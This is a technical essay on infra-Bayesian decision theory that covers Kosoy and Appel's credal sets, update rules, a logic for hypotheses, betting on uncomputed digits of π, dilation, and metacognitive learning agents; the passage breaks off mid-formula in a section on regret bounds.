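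The agent puts exact probabilities on hypotheses but not on a digit of π, which may seem odd. Kosoy notes that we can also treat the prior and all its hypotheses as one larger object, the mixture of the sets. This gives the same values, since the worst case in each hypothesis is independent of the worst case in the others. But somebody still has to choose exact weights for the mixture, a difficulty infra-Bayesianism shares with ordinary Bayesianism.

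Kosoy wants the weights to favour simple hypotheses. She and Appel did not define such a prior in their work on physicalism, but on AXRP she sketches one way to build one. She replaces the programs in Solomonoff induction with oracle machines, which can query an outside source for bits. Nothing constrains the source's answers, so each machine's hypothesis is the convex set of distributions that the possible answers generate.

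A machine that takes one bit as input and prints it twice can print 00 or 11. The convex set it generates expresses the hypothesis "the bit equals the output". A machine that prints the bit followed by its opposite generates the set for "the bit differs from the output". Both machines are very short, so the prior gives both hypotheses substantial weight. The agent doesn't need to know in advance how its screen is connected to its programs, because the prior covers many possible connections and the possibility that there is none.

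A bounded agent's hypotheses must be easy to compute as well as short. A hypothesis that includes the program for the 10^100th digit of π would be short and correct, but impossible to use. Kosoy therefore assumes only that the world has *some* regularities that are simple and easy to compute.

### Updating on evidence

Suppose a screen shows the program's output correctly with probability 0.9, whether the program returns 0 or 1. The agent is otherwise totally ignorant of the output. It will look at the screen and then guess, again for a prize of 1. Its best plan is to trust the screen, which has a lower expectation of 0.9. Always guessing 1 has a lower expectation of 0, because the program might return 0.

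Now the screen shows a 1. The most obvious way to update a credal set is to apply Bayes' rule to every distribution in it, which economists call full Bayesian updating. One distribution in the set assigns probability 1 to the output being 0, another assigns probability 1 to the output being 1, and the update doesn't change either probability. The agent is therefore as ignorant as before, and each guess has a lower expectation of 0. The agent had a good plan before it saw the screen, but now it has no reason to follow that plan.

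The infra-Bayesian rule avoids this by carrying two more pieces of information along with each distribution. The first is a scale factor, the probability that the distribution gave to what the agent has seen. The other is a constant, the expected payoff from the histories that did not occur. Let E be the set of states that fit the observation, f the payoff from the action under consideration, and g the payoff that the agent's plan would have earned outside E. The value of the action after the update is

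$$\min_{P \in K} \left[ \sum_{\omega \in E} P(\omega)\, f(\omega) + \sum_{\omega \notin E} P(\omega)\, g(\omega) \right]$$

The first sum contains the scale factor, because the probabilities inside E add up to P(E) and are not rescaled to 1. The second sum is the constant. *Elementary Infra-Bayesianism*, an informal introduction, describes g as how much one cares about what happens in regions that the evidence makes impossible or very unlikely.

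With the screen showing a 1, the calculation is:

| True output | Scale factor | Constant | Value of guessing 1 | Value of guessing 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Worst case | | | 0.9 | 0 |

If the true output is 0, the screen would most likely have shown a 0 and the agent would have won, which is where the constant of 0.9 comes from. The agent now guesses 1, as it had planned. The scale factors alone would not have been enough, because without the constants both guesses would have a worst case of 0.

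The formula is the lower expectation of a complete plan with one part of the plan fixed. An action that looks best after the observation therefore also looked best beforehand, given the rest of the plan. Decision theorists call this property dynamic consistency. When K contains only one distribution, the constant is the same for every action and the scale factor does not affect their order, so the rule gives the same decisions as Bayes' rule.

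Removing universes, as in the example with two programs, is the special case where 1 is the highest possible payoff and g is 1 everywhere outside E. An excluded universe then has a value of 1 and can never be worse than the remaining universes, so the minimum depends only on those. Kosoy and Appel's work on programs builds in this convention. Instead of probability distributions, they use measures whose total can be less than 1, and they count the missing part as zero loss, the best possible outcome.

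The rule can behave strangely when g is low. Suppose the agent runs a program and is totally ignorant about what it will return. If the program returns 1, the agent gets nothing whatever it does. If it returns 0, the agent can choose between a payoff of 1 and a payoff of 0.5. When the program returns 0, the agent should take the payoff of 1. But the rule uses the worst case over the complete plan, which includes the case where the program returns 1. That worst case is 0 for both options, so the agent is indifferent. A prior over hypotheses solves this. If the agent gives probability 0.2 to "the program returns 0", the better payoff contributes 0.2 to the value of the plan and the worse one only 0.1.

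A harder problem is that an agent's beliefs can no longer be separated from its payoffs. Two agents can start with the same credal set and see the same screen, yet rank the same bets differently because they stood to receive different payoffs in the histories that did not occur. Under Bayes' rule, by contrast, an agent's probabilities after an observation do not depend on what it wants.

One might also ask why an agent that has seen the screen should care what its earlier self would have preferred. Kosoy replies that a Bayesian faces the same question, since priors are subjective and nothing forces today's beliefs to follow from yesterday's. Her reason for wanting consistency comes from learning theory. *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* presents infra-Bayesianism as a framework for studying learning, with regret as one of its basic concepts. Regret bounds measure performance from the standpoint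 of the prior, so an algorithm designed to meet them should keep judging its choices from that standpoint.

Kosoy allows that an earlier self can have good reason to trust a later self's judgement over its own. For example, an agent may run a computation on a computer. If we look only at the agent's beliefs about the outside world, the result can change them in ways that the usual update rule does not allow. Kosoy treats the result as one more observation, so that the usual rule applies again.

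On AXRP, Kosoy acknowledges that Gilboa and Schmeidler had already considered an equivalent rule, though they expressed it through preferences between policies rather than sets of measures with constants attached. She claims novelty for the mathematical form, its combination with reinforcement learning, and its application to problems in which something predicts the agent's choice. *Updating Ambiguous Beliefs* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1993) also defines "maximum likelihood" rules for sets of distributions, which keep only the distributions that gave the observation the highest probability and apply Bayes' rule to them. In the screen example, only the distribution that is certain of 1 remains, so the agent again guesses 1.

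### A language for hypotheses

We can list the members of {00, 11} by hand, but we can't list the universes for a hundred programs that way. Kosoy has proposed a formal language, infra-Bayesian logic, in which a short formula can stand for a large credal set. In this logic, "and" means the intersection of two sets, and "or" means the smallest convex set that contains both.

In the one-bit example, "the bit equals the output and the bit differs from the output" is a contradiction, because the two sets share no distribution. Replacing "and" with "or" gives total ignorance over all four pairs. This is weaker than the equal mixture, because "or" allows any probability of a match from 0 to 1, while the mixture fixes it at 1/2. The language also has quantifiers, such as "there is an output that the bit equals", which drops the output and keeps only what the hypothesis implies about the bit. In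 this example, the hypothesis implies nothing about the bit.

In the basic version, a theory is a list of statements that one formula entails another, meaning that the first formula's set lies inside the second's. This version has no symbols for "not" or "if".

Some familiar laws of logic fail. Let A be "the program returns 0", B "the program returns 1", and C "each output has probability 1/2". "A or B" covers every distribution over the two outputs, so "C and (A or B)" is the same as C. But "C and A" is a contradiction, since no distribution can give 0 both probability 1 and probability 1/2. "C and B" is a contradiction for the same reason, so "(C and A) or (C and B)" is one too. In ordinary logic, that formula would be equivalent to "C and (A or B)".

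The language gives each hypothesis a length, so a prior can favour simple hypotheses directly, for example by giving a theory of length l a weight proportional to 2^(−2l). The language can also describe processes that unfold over time. For example, suppose a device has two states, which the agent cannot observe. At each step it switches to the other state with probability at least 2/3, and the agent knows nothing more about it. After t steps, the guaranteed probability that the device is in the state where perfect switching would have put it is (2/3)^t. A few formulas for the starting state and the switching rule specify all of this.

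Kosoy's full proposal is a higher-order logic, so its formulas can be about hypotheses as well as programs and physical states. Nobody has yet found a satisfactory semantics for it, meaning a systematic way to assign a mathematical object to every formula. The proposal requires each operation to be continuous, so that small changes in the inputs make only small changes in the result. "And" is not continuous when there are infinitely many states. For example, the hypothesis that a particle is exactly at position 0 contradicts the hypothesis that it is exactly at position 1/n, however large n is. But as n grows, the second hypothesis converges to the first, and the conjunction of the two limits is the consistent hypothesis that the particle is at position 0.

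A later attempt to repair the logic used several other kinds of mathematical space, but none worked. It is unclear whether the obstacle is a technicality or a sign of a deeper problem. The first-order version works when the sets are finite, so the obstacle doesn't affect a finite list of programs with finitely many outputs and physical states. It would matter for an agent with hypotheses about hypotheses.

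Checking whether a set of formulas in ordinary propositional logic is consistent is NP-hard. Kosoy conjectures that the corresponding problem for credal sets takes polynomial time when the sets are defined entirely by linear equations on the probabilities. She has a candidate algorithm for a related problem about linear subspaces, but no complete proof that it works.

### How much logic does the formalism enforce?

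Each universe in Γ gives a program exactly one output, so no distribution in any hypothesis assigns positive probability to a program returning both 0 and 1, or to two runs of the same program giving different outputs. Kosoy and Appel also specify which histories fit which universes. If the agent tells its computer to run r and the computer returns i, that history fits only the universes where y(r) = i.

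The formalism does not require the outputs of different programs to be consistent with each other. Suppose a third program runs two others and returns 1 exactly when their outputs differ. If all three return 0 or 1, there are eight universes, but only 000, 011, 101 and 110 obey this rule. Total ignorance allows all eight. An agent that starts in total ignorance and sees the first two programs return 0 and 1 therefore still has no opinion about the third, even though the third program's code implies that it returns 1.

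A hypothesis can include the rule by leaving out the other four universes. Kosoy and Appel prove that the third program is then redundant, meaning that one can remove it from the list, apply the bridge transform, and work out the program's output afterwards with the same result. But the agent needs a hypothesis that contains the rule, because the formalism does not derive the rule from the code.

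This also applies to proofs. The list R can include a program that checks whether a given text is a valid proof, and the agent can run it. Suppose the checker accepts a proof that program r returns 0. Γ still contains universes in which the checker accepts this proof and r returns 1, so the agent learns something about r only if it has a hypothesis that excludes those universes. One such hypothesis would be that whatever the checker accepts is true. This hypothesis is short, and the agent can test it on programs it has enough compute to run.

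## How should such an agent bet on a result it cannot compute?

Suppose someone offers the agent a ticket that costs 1 and pays 3 if a certain digit of π, which the agent has not computed, is even. Buying the ticket gains 2 if the digit is even and loses 1 if it is odd. Under a distribution that gives "even" probability p, the expected gain is

$$2p - (1 - p) = 3p - 1$$

Declining is worth 0, so buying is better whenever p is above 1/3. If the agent's credal set contains only p = 0.5, buying is worth 0.5 and the agent buys. If the set is the interval from 0.4 to 0.6, the worst distribution has p = 0.4, which gives a lower expectation of 0.2, so the agent still buys. Under total ignorance the set includes p = 0, so the lower expectation is −1 and the agent declines.

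Even if the ticket cost a penny and paid a million, the totally ignorant agent would decline it, because buying it would still have a negative lower expectation. The agent would also decline a ticket that paid 3 if the digit were odd, although one of the two tickets must win. But it would accept both together, because it would pay 2 and be certain to receive 3.

### What running the program is worth

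Now suppose the agent can run the program before it decides, at no cost. Its best plan is to buy the ticket if the digit is even and decline if it is odd. This plan has an expected gain of 2p. The value of running the program is the lower expectation of this plan minus that of the agent's best choice without running it:

| Probability of "even" | Choice without running | Lower expectation | Lower expectation if it runs first | Value of running |
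|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Buy | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | Buy | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 0 to 1 | Decline | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A little Knightian uncertainty makes the program more valuable, because the agent gives more weight to the chance of buying a losing ticket. The value peaks at 2/3 when the lowest probability in the set is 1/3. Below that, the agent would decline the ticket anyway, and the value falls to 0.2 when the lowest probability is 0.1 and to zero when it is 0.

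The totally ignorant agent's worst case is an odd digit. In that case it gains nothing whether or not it ran the program, so it would refuse to pay even a tiny fee to run it, although it knows the least about the digit.

Statisticians have met the same problem in choosing a treatment when even unlimited data would not fully determine its effect. In *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification*, Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye (2026) show that in a large class of these problems, a decision-maker who maximises worst-case welfare can do no better than to ignore all the data.

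Under total ignorance, running a program is worthless only if knowing its output would not improve the agent's worst case. Suppose the agent may buy one ticket, on the output being either even or odd. Running the program guarantees a gain of 2, because the agent will know which ticket wins. Without running it, an agent that cannot randomise would buy neither ticket and gain nothing, so running the program is worth 2.

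A prior over hypotheses can also give the agent a reason to run the program. Suppose the agent gives probability 0.2 to the hypothesis that the digit is equally likely to be even or odd, and 0.8 to total ignorance. Buying the ticket immediately is worth 0.2 × 0.5 − 0.8 × 1 = −0.7, and declining is worth 0. Running the program first is worth 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.2, so the agent would pay a fee of up to 0.2 to do so. The agent has some reason to run the program whenever it is unsure of the answer and its prior includes a hypothesis that guarantees "even" a positive probability.

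### The objection from pseudorandom numbers

Pseudorandom numbers, such as the digits of π, look random in statistical tests, although a short program can produce them. In the online discussion of Kosoy and Appel's original articles on infra-Bayesianism, one reader objected that an agent with Knightian uncertainty about pseudorandom numbers will treat them as the choices of a hostile superintelligence until it has proof to the contrary. A logical inductor would instead assign them probabilities as if they were coin tosses. The reader also complained that the infra-Bayesian agent's beliefs depend on its utility function, unlike a logical inductor's.

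According to the reader, the trouble comes from hypotheses that leave an imagined adversary some power, but not enough to make resistance useless, rather than from total ignorance. The reader's example is an agent that understands all of physics except one kind of particle. A laboratory records data from these particles and processes it on an insecure computer. For all the agent knows, the data could be the sequence that installs a hostile program on the computer, so the agent might blow up the laboratory.

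Kosoy replied that, by definition, no efficient algorithm can distinguish pseudorandom numbers from random ones, so a bounded infra-Bayesian agent cannot either. Kosoy added that the agent starts with a prior over hypotheses, and that its Knightian uncertainty can grow or shrink as it updates.

The agent's prior has to include the hypothesis that the digits are coin tosses. If no test that takes little compute can distinguish the digits from coin tosses, no such test will refute this hypothesis. But no test will refute total ignorance either, because the set of all distributions includes the one for coin tosses. An agent whose only hypothesis was total ignorance would keep declining bets however many digits it had seen.

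Together, the replies work well for an agent that bets many times. Suppose the agent can buy up to 10,000 tickets, one after another, each on a different digit, and learns each result before the next offer. It gives probability 0.01 to the digits being independent tosses of a fair coin and 0.99 to total ignorance. If it buys every ticket, it could lose 10,000. A better plan is to keep buying until it is 10 behind and then stop, which loses at most 10 under total ignorance.

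If the digits are fair coin tosses, the agent will probably never have to stop. Let q be the chance that its total ever falls 1 below its current level. The next ticket either loses, or gains 2 and leaves the total needing to fall by 3. So q = 1/2 + q³/2, which gives q ≈ 0.618. The chance of ever falling 10 behind is q^10, or about 0.8%. The plan therefore gains at least 4,950 on average, and its value under the whole prior is at least

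$$0.01 \times 4950 - 0.99 \times 10 \approx 39.6$$

The agent buys the tickets even though it assigns 99% of its prior to total ignorance. Appel describes the same behaviour in an agent that is unsure whether it can predict certain bits. That agent bets on the bits occasionally and stops if it keeps losing.

The plan should also succeed on the real digits, because of Kosoy's point about algorithms that use little computation. Following the plan takes almost no computation, so if it did much worse on the digits than on coin tosses, it would give us a way to tell them apart with little computation. Nobody has proved that the digits of π are pseudorandom in this sense, but the argument would apply to any sequence that is.

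The replies are weaker when the agent bets only once. It then buys the ticket without running the program only if it gives the coin-toss hypothesis more than 2/3 of its prior. Whether to destroy the laboratory is also a single, irreversible decision. Suppose the agent loses 100 by destroying it and would lose 1,000 to a hostile program. If the agent gives probability w to the hypothesis that the data could be anything, leaving the laboratory alone is worth −1,000w, and the agent destroys it when w is above 0.1. A Bayesian would also account for how unlikely particle data is to contain a working hostile program, whereas the infra-Bayesian agent treats this as certain within that hypothesis.

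Whether such an agent behaves sensibly in the laboratory therefore depends on its prior. Kosoy's preference for simple hypotheses may not help, because a hypothesis that leaves the particles unexplained can be shorter than one that explains them.

The complaint about utility functions is partly right, and neither of Kosoy's replies addresses it. The agent's initial credal set does not depend on what it wants, but the distribution that determines its choice changes with the ticket, from p = 0 for a ticket on even to p = 1 for a ticket on odd. No single probability explains why the agent declines both tickets, since p and 1 − p cannot both be below 1/3. The infra-Bayesian update also makes the agent's later beliefs depend on its payoffs.

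### Dilation

Free information can also make a maximin agent worse off. Let X be the toss of a fair coin, with 1 for heads and 0 for tails. Let Y be the output of a program that returns 0 or 1, and suppose the agent is totally ignorant about Y. The coin is unrelated to the program, so X and Y are independent under every distribution in the agent's credal set. Someone who knows both bits then tells the agent Z = X xor Y, which is 0 if the bits match and 1 if they differ.

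Let q now be the probability that Y is 1. Whatever q is, Z is equally likely to be 0 or 1. If the agent learns that Z is 0, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(X{=}1 \mid Z{=}0) = \frac{P(X{=}1,\ Y{=}1)}{P(Z{=}0)} = \frac{q/2}{1/2} = q$$

Since q can be anything from 0 to 1, the probability of heads, which was exactly 0.5, can now be anything in that interval. If Z is 1, the probability of heads is 1 − q, which covers the same interval. Seidenfeld and Wasserman (1993), in *Dilation for Sets of Probabilities*, use the term dilation for cases like this, where the bounds on a probability widen whichever result the agent observes.

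Now suppose the ticket costs 1 and pays 3 if the coin landed heads. Before the agent hears about Z, it expects a profit of 0.5 from the ticket, so it buys. If the agent updates by applying Bayes' rule to every distribution in its set, then after hearing Z its lower expectation for the profit is −1, and it declines. An agent that foresaw this would pay up to 0.5 not to be told Z.

*Can free evidence be bad?* (Bradley and Steele 2016) discusses a bet of almost the same form. Two urns hold ten marbles each. Ten of the marbles are black and ten are white, but the agent does not know how they are divided between the urns. A fair coin selects an urn, and the agent can bet on the colour of a marble drawn from it, winning 3 if it is black and losing 1 if it is white. The bet's expected value is 1 until the agent learns which urn the coin selected, after which it could be anything from −1 to 3, so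 a maximin agent would pay up to 1 to remain ignorant.

I. J. Good proved in 1967 that an agent with a single distribution never has a reason to refuse free evidence. Without the evidence, the agent can do no better than choose the option with the highest average payoff. With it, the agent can choose the best option for each possible result, so its average payoff is at least as high. Wasserman and Seidenfeld (1994) point out in *The dilation phenomenon in robust Bayesian inference* that dilation conflicts with Good's result.

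Bradley and Steele explain the conflict by comparing the credal set to a committee. In the coin example, one member is sure that Y is 1 and another is sure that Y is 0. When they learn that Z is 0, the first concludes that the coin landed heads and the second that it landed tails. Either would be glad to learn Z if they could then decide alone whether to buy the ticket. But under maximin the committee follows its most pessimistic member, and once it knows Z, one member is always sure that the ticket will lose.

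In *Demystifying Dilation*, Pedersen and Wheeler defend credal sets by pointing out that dilation cannot occur if the agent knows that the two events are independent. The agent in the coin example does not know this about X and Z. If Y is 0, Z equals X, and if Y is 1, Z is the opposite of X. Either way Z determines X, but the agent can't work out X without knowing Y. Once it knows that Z is 0, a bet on the coin is also a bet on the program, so it makes sense to be equally unsure of both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that an interval leaves out information that the full set contains. Here the two intervals from 0 to 1 do not show that X and Y are now certain to be equal.

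This justifies the change in the agent's beliefs, but not paying to avoid it. The infra-Bayesian update removes the reason to pay. Suppose the agent plans to buy the ticket whatever Z is, and then learns that Z is 0. The update counts the expected gain from both values of Z, each weighted by its probability of 1/2:

| Output Y | From buying at Z = 0 | From buying at Z = 1 | Total if it buys now | Total if it declines now |
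|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Worst case | | | 0.5 | −0.5 |

The agent buys the ticket, as it had planned. It can always plan to ignore a piece of evidence, so its best plan with the evidence is at least as good as its best plan without it. It therefore never has to pay to avoid free evidence.

However, the update does not undo the dilation. Suppose the agent can buy the ticket only if Z is 0. The case where Z is 1 then contributes nothing, so buying has a worst case of −0.5 and the agent declines. This is reasonable, because the ticket is now just a bet on Y. But it means the agent's decision depends on whether it would have had the same offer if Z had been 1.

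The update also doesn't ensure that evidence has value. The totally ignorant agent still gains nothing by running the program before betting on the program's own output. But if the ticket is on the coin, running the program for Y is valuable once the agent knows Z, because the agent can then work out X and buy the ticket only if the coin landed heads. This plan gains 2 with probability 1/2 under every distribution in the set, so it is worth 1, compared with 0.5 for buying without running the program.

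### Alternatives to maximin

An agent with a credal set does not have to use maximin. Under E-admissibility, a rule due to Levi, an option is permissible if it has the highest expected value under at least one distribution in the set. Minimax regret compares each option with the best one available in each state, and selects the option whose largest shortfall is smallest. The rules give different advice about the ticket on the digit only under total ignorance:

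| Probability of "even" | Maximin | E-admissibility | Minimax regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Buy | Buy | Buy |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | Buy | Buy | Buy |
| 0 to 1 | Decline | Either | Buy |

Under total ignorance, E-admissibility permits both buying and declining, because buying is better if p is above 1/3 and declining is better if p is below it. If running the program costs 0.1, E-admissibility also permits the agent to pay to run it first, because doing so is the best option for any p between 0.05 and 0.9. Maximin forbids paying this fee.

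An agent that follows E-admissibility may therefore need a further rule to choose among the permitted options. Bradley argues that when uncertainty is severe, rationality may only rule out some of the options, so he does not regard the need for a further rule as a defect.

E-admissibility can also rule out the option that maximin selects. Suppose the agent must choose between a ticket on even, a ticket on odd and a sure payment of 0.4. Maximin selects the payment. But for every value of p, one of the tickets has an expected value of at least 0.5, so the payment is not the best option under any distribution. If the agent can toss a fair coin to choose between the tickets, its expected gain is 0.5 whatever the digit is, and maximin also rules out the payment. In Kosoy and Appel's theory, a coin is part of the environment, so the agent needs a hypothesis under which the coin is fair and independent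 of the digit.

Bradley and Steele favour a more permissive rule, which excludes an option only if some other option is better under every distribution. They say this rule ordinarily agrees with E-admissibility when the credal set is closed and convex. The agreement also requires that the agent can randomise. In the sure payment example, neither ticket alone beats the payment under every distribution, so without the coin the rule does not exclude the payment. Bradley and Steele prove that their rule never requires an agent to pay to avoid free evidence, although it sometimes permits the agent to do so. In the coin example with ordinary updating, the rule permits both buying and declining after the agent learns Z. The agent cannot predict which it will do, so the rule permits it either to listen or to pay a small fee not to.

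Under minimax regret, the agent buys the ticket on the digit, because buying has a regret of 1 if the digit is odd, while declining has a regret of 2 if it is even. If the agent can randomise, it does better by buying with probability 2/3, which gives an expected regret of 2/3 whether the digit is even or odd. Montiel Olea and colleagues find that in their treatment problems, too, every rule that minimises the largest regret sometimes randomises when the data leave enough of the treatment's effect undetermined. Running the program reduces the regret to zero, so under minimax regret, unlike maximin, a totally ignorant agent has a reason to compute and would pay up to 2/3 to run the program.

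The drawback of minimax regret is that an option the agent does not take can change its choice. Suppose the agent cannot randomise, and the seller adds a ticket on odd but allows it to buy only one ticket. If the agent buys the ticket on even and the digit is odd, it loses 1 when it could have gained 2, a regret of 3. The ticket on odd has the same largest regret. Declining both has a largest regret of 2, so the agent now declines both instead of buying the ticket on even.

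Kosoy says that minimax regret reduces to maximin if the hypotheses can depend on the utility function. Minimising the largest regret is the same as applying maximin after subtracting the best available payoff in each state from every payoff in that state. The agent's hypotheses would then depend on its goals from the start, which makes the reader's complaint about utility functions harder to answer.

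She prefers maximin because it guarantees that, in the long run, the agent earns at least the lower expectation of any true hypothesis it can learn. She also reports an unpublished theorem that, under mild assumptions, one can express almost any desired guarantee as a maximin problem. But for a single ticket under total ignorance, maximin guarantees only that the agent will not lose its stake.

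## How would such an agent learn about computations and choose which to run?

Kosoy's answer is a design she called Turing reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Kosoy connects such an agent to a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. The agent can act on the outside world and can also use the computer to run a program for a limited time and read the output. Kosoy proposed this in 2019, in an online discussion with Abram Demski, a co-author of *Embedded Agency*. She called the idea "rather half-baked" and wrote that she had not yet worked out the details.

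The agent's prior assumes that repeated runs of a program agree. Kosoy would allow the prior to include more about how programs work, but not the ability to prove theorems about them, because she thinks that would take too much computation. The agent uses incomplete hypotheses to represent the rest of what it knows about programs. One might be that a light on a machine behaves like the output of a certain program.

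A conventional learner fixes its use of computation in advance, because its designer has to leave out any hypothesis that takes too much computation to evaluate. Kosoy's agent can consider a hypothesis that refers to a computationally demanding program without running the program. Running it is one of the agent's actions, so the agent can wait until the output would be worth the time. Comparing every possible plan would also take too much computation, so Kosoy asks only for a learning algorithm with low regret.

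### Learning by thinking

Demski wanted a theory to explain how an agent that knows the rules of chess can get better by thinking, without playing more games. Kosoy replied with an argument about two programs, P1 and P2, that always return the same output. P1 is short but slow, and P2 is long but fast.

Suppose a machine displays a 24-digit number, and a minute later a light comes on if the number is prime. The agent can bet on the light during that minute. Program P1 divides the number by every integer from 2 up to its square root, which can take about 17 minutes at a billion divisions a second. Program P2 uses a more sophisticated test that takes less than a second. Three hypotheses are all true: H1, that the light shows the output of P1; H2, that it shows the output of P2; and M, that P1 and P2 are equivalent.

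Long hypotheses take more evidence to learn. Suppose P1 is 200 bits long and P2 is 2,000, and the agent's prior halves the weight of a hypothesis for every extra bit. If half the displayed numbers are prime, each correct prediction roughly doubles the odds on a hypothesis against the rival view that the light is a coin toss. By this rough Bayesian estimate, the evidence needed is:

| Hypothesis | Time to predict the light | Observations of the light | Comparisons of P1 and P2 |
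|---|---|---|---|
| H1 | Up to 17 minutes | 200 | 0 |
| H2 | Under a second | 2,000 | 0 |
| H1 and M | Under a second | 200 | 2,200 |

The agent can learn H1 by running P1 after each bet closes, but P1 is too slow to help it bet. H2 would help, but the agent would have to watch the light 2,000 times to learn it directly. M is only about programs, so the agent can test it in spare computing time by running P1 and P2 on the same numbers.

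H1 and M together guarantee at least as much as H2. In every computational universe that M allows, P1 and P2 return the same output. Under H1 the light matches P1, so under both hypotheses it also matches P2. The intersection of H1 and M therefore lies inside H2, and for any payoff f,

$$\min_{P \in H_1 \cap M} E_P[f] \ \ge\ \min_{P \in H_2} E_P[f]$$

Suppose the agent runs P2, bets on its output and wins 1 if the output is right. Under H1 alone, the plan's lower expectation is 0, because H1 allows universes in which P2 returns the wrong answer. Under H1 and M together, the lower expectation is 1.

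Kosoy suggests making this a general requirement. An agent should be able to learn any combination of a mathematical hypothesis and a physical one, if it runs enough computational experiments for the complexity of the mathematical hypothesis and makes enough physical observations for the complexity of the physical one.

The argument covers the number of experiments and observations, but not the work of finding M. There are about 2^2000 programs as long as P2, and the agent cannot compare them all with P1, so it needs a class of hypotheses with enough structure to search efficiently. The argument also requires a fast program to exist. Nobody knows one for digits of π as far out as the 10^100th, so the agent may never determine that digit's parity this way.

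Kosoy later compared three benchmarks for the agent's regret, which differ in how much use they make of the computer. In the example with the light, they work as follows:

- A benchmark that ignores the computer guarantees nothing on each bet, even under H1 and M. An agent can meet it without learning anything useful about programs.
- A logically omniscient benchmark guarantees 1 on each bet under H1 alone, and would do so even if no fast program existed. Meeting it is usually infeasible.
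- Kosoy's preferred benchmark knows which hypothesis is true but has to use the computer to find out what programs return. It guarantees 0 under H1 alone and 1 under H1 and M.

### Which hypotheses are feasible?

In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), Kosoy renamed the design "metacognitive agents" and explained why such agents need incomplete hypotheses about programs in particular. No algorithm can work out what every program does, so no computable hypothesis about programs can be both complete and correct. The outside world may be easier to describe. If it follows some program P, then "the world behaves like P" is a short and exactly correct hypothesis, even though the agent still does not know what P does. So in a computable world, an agent could do without incomplete hypotheses about physics, but it would still need them for mathematics.

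Kosoy suggests starting with tree automata as hypotheses about programs. These are simple machines that read branching expressions and have a fixed number of internal states. Existing algorithms let a learner identify an unknown automaton by asking for its output on a chosen input, or by proposing a complete automaton and asking for an input on which the proposal is wrong. The number of questions grows only polynomially with the number of states.

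Kosoy's agent can answer a question about a chosen input by running a program. No computer can reliably find an input on which a proposal fails, but the agent can test the proposal on randomly chosen programs. It can also use the proposal to answer questions as they come up until the proposal gives a wrong answer, and the number of mistakes is then polynomial too.

Finite automata are much less expressive than programs in general. For example, no finite automaton can tell primes from other numbers. An automaton can also have far more states than the length of its description suggests. One that tracks a hundred independent yes-or-no facts has 2^100 states, though a short text can describe it. Kosoy wants the number of questions to depend on the length of the description, but the existing results do not guarantee this.

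Hypotheses about the outside world raise the same problem. Kosoy lists the classes for which efficient learning algorithms exist, chiefly Markov decision processes with few states. In a Markov decision process, the probabilities of what happens next depend only on the present state and the agent's action. Efficient algorithms also exist for some larger processes with a suitable linear structure. But Kosoy considers all these classes inadequate because they exclude irreversible events, usually give no preference to simple hypotheses, and are too limited to describe the real world. For example, a hundred objects with ten possible states each have 10^100 joint states.

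Allowing every program as a hypothesis would remove the limit on what the agent can describe, but programs can use any amount of time or never stop. Kosoy is looking for a language between these extremes that builds large models out of small parts. One candidate has two operations. One combines parts that do not interact, and the other places fast processes inside slower ones. Finding the best policy takes time polynomial in the length of the model's description. In 2023 Kosoy still listed regret bounds for this language, and a version with credal sets, as work to be done.

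### Irreversible mistakes

Kosoy dropped "reinforcement learning" from the name because the term implies that the agent can learn from its mistakes. Some mistakes are irreversible, and Kosoy calls the situations they lead to traps. Suppose an agent must choose permanently between actions A and B. In one world, A earns 1 at every step and B earns nothing, while in another the payoffs are reversed. If the agent chooses A with probability p, its expected regret over T steps is (1 − p)T in the first world and pT in the second. At least one of these is T/2 or more, so no algorithm can have low regret in both worlds.

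Computational experiments are less risky than physical ones, because an agent that runs the wrong program usually loses only some time and can then run another. Kosoy therefore thinks it reasonable to assume that running most programs does no irreversible harm. Given this assumption, an agent that survives long enough can learn most facts about computations and use them to approximate the best plan under its prior about the physical world. This would help an agent that can't work out what to do with a sensible prior, but it wouldn't enable the agent to learn which of the two worlds it is in.

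The agent can also use simulation to learn where trial and error is safe. In another of Kosoy's sketches, the agent's prior includes traps, but the agent can efficiently compute what the prior predicts after any history. By simulating many histories, it might find a group of actions that never leads to long-term losses, and then experiment with those actions in the real world. As new observations rule out some of the dangers, it can keep looking for more actions that are safe to try.

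Kosoy has also sketched how learning would work for a physicalist agent, which has no fixed boundary with the world. The hypotheses of such an agent describe which programs the universe is running, and the agent's own program may be one of them. The sketch divides the agent into three modules:

- The simulator is a general-purpose computer that runs computational experiments, such as rough simulations of possible plans.
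- The learner decides which experiments to run and learns from the results.
- The controller handles observations and actions in the outside world.

During training, the learner works only with the simulator. When training ends, it writes a program that the controller runs in the outside world. The agent's prior about physics stays fixed and assigns a credal set over physical states to each computational universe. The learner's hypotheses are only about mathematics. Kosoy's learning condition requires that, whichever of these hypotheses is true, the learner's regret vanishes as its computing resources grow.

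The condition does not cover programs that never stop, because the agent can refute a hypothesis about such a program's output only if the hypothesis includes a deadline.

The learner also has to choose some of its experiments at random. If it tested whether P1 and P2 are equivalent by running them on a predictable list of numbers, some distributions in its credal set would make the programs agree on exactly those numbers and differ on all others. The tests would then guarantee nothing about the untested numbers.

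Kosoy's assumption about side effects can be challenged, because running a program affects the world physically. A detailed simulation might contain minds whose suffering matters, and a simulated agent might try to attack the system that runs it. Kosoy replies that the algorithm gets no observations from outside during training, so nothing inside it is likely to learn how to attack. She adds that the learner does account for the effects of the program it writes for the controller. These replies lessen the concern about attacks but don't address the moral problem of simulating minds that might suffer.

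### What researchers have proved

Researchers have proved several bounds on infra-Bayesian regret, but the bounds described here concern uncertainty about the results of actions, and none of them concerns uncertainty about computations. Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, give the most general treatment. In their setting, a hypothesis h assigns a credal set over observations to each action. Let f_h(a) be the lower expectation of the reward from action a. The regret over T rounds is

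$$\max_{\theta} \left( T \cdot \max_a f_h(a) - E_\theta\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t\right] \right)$$

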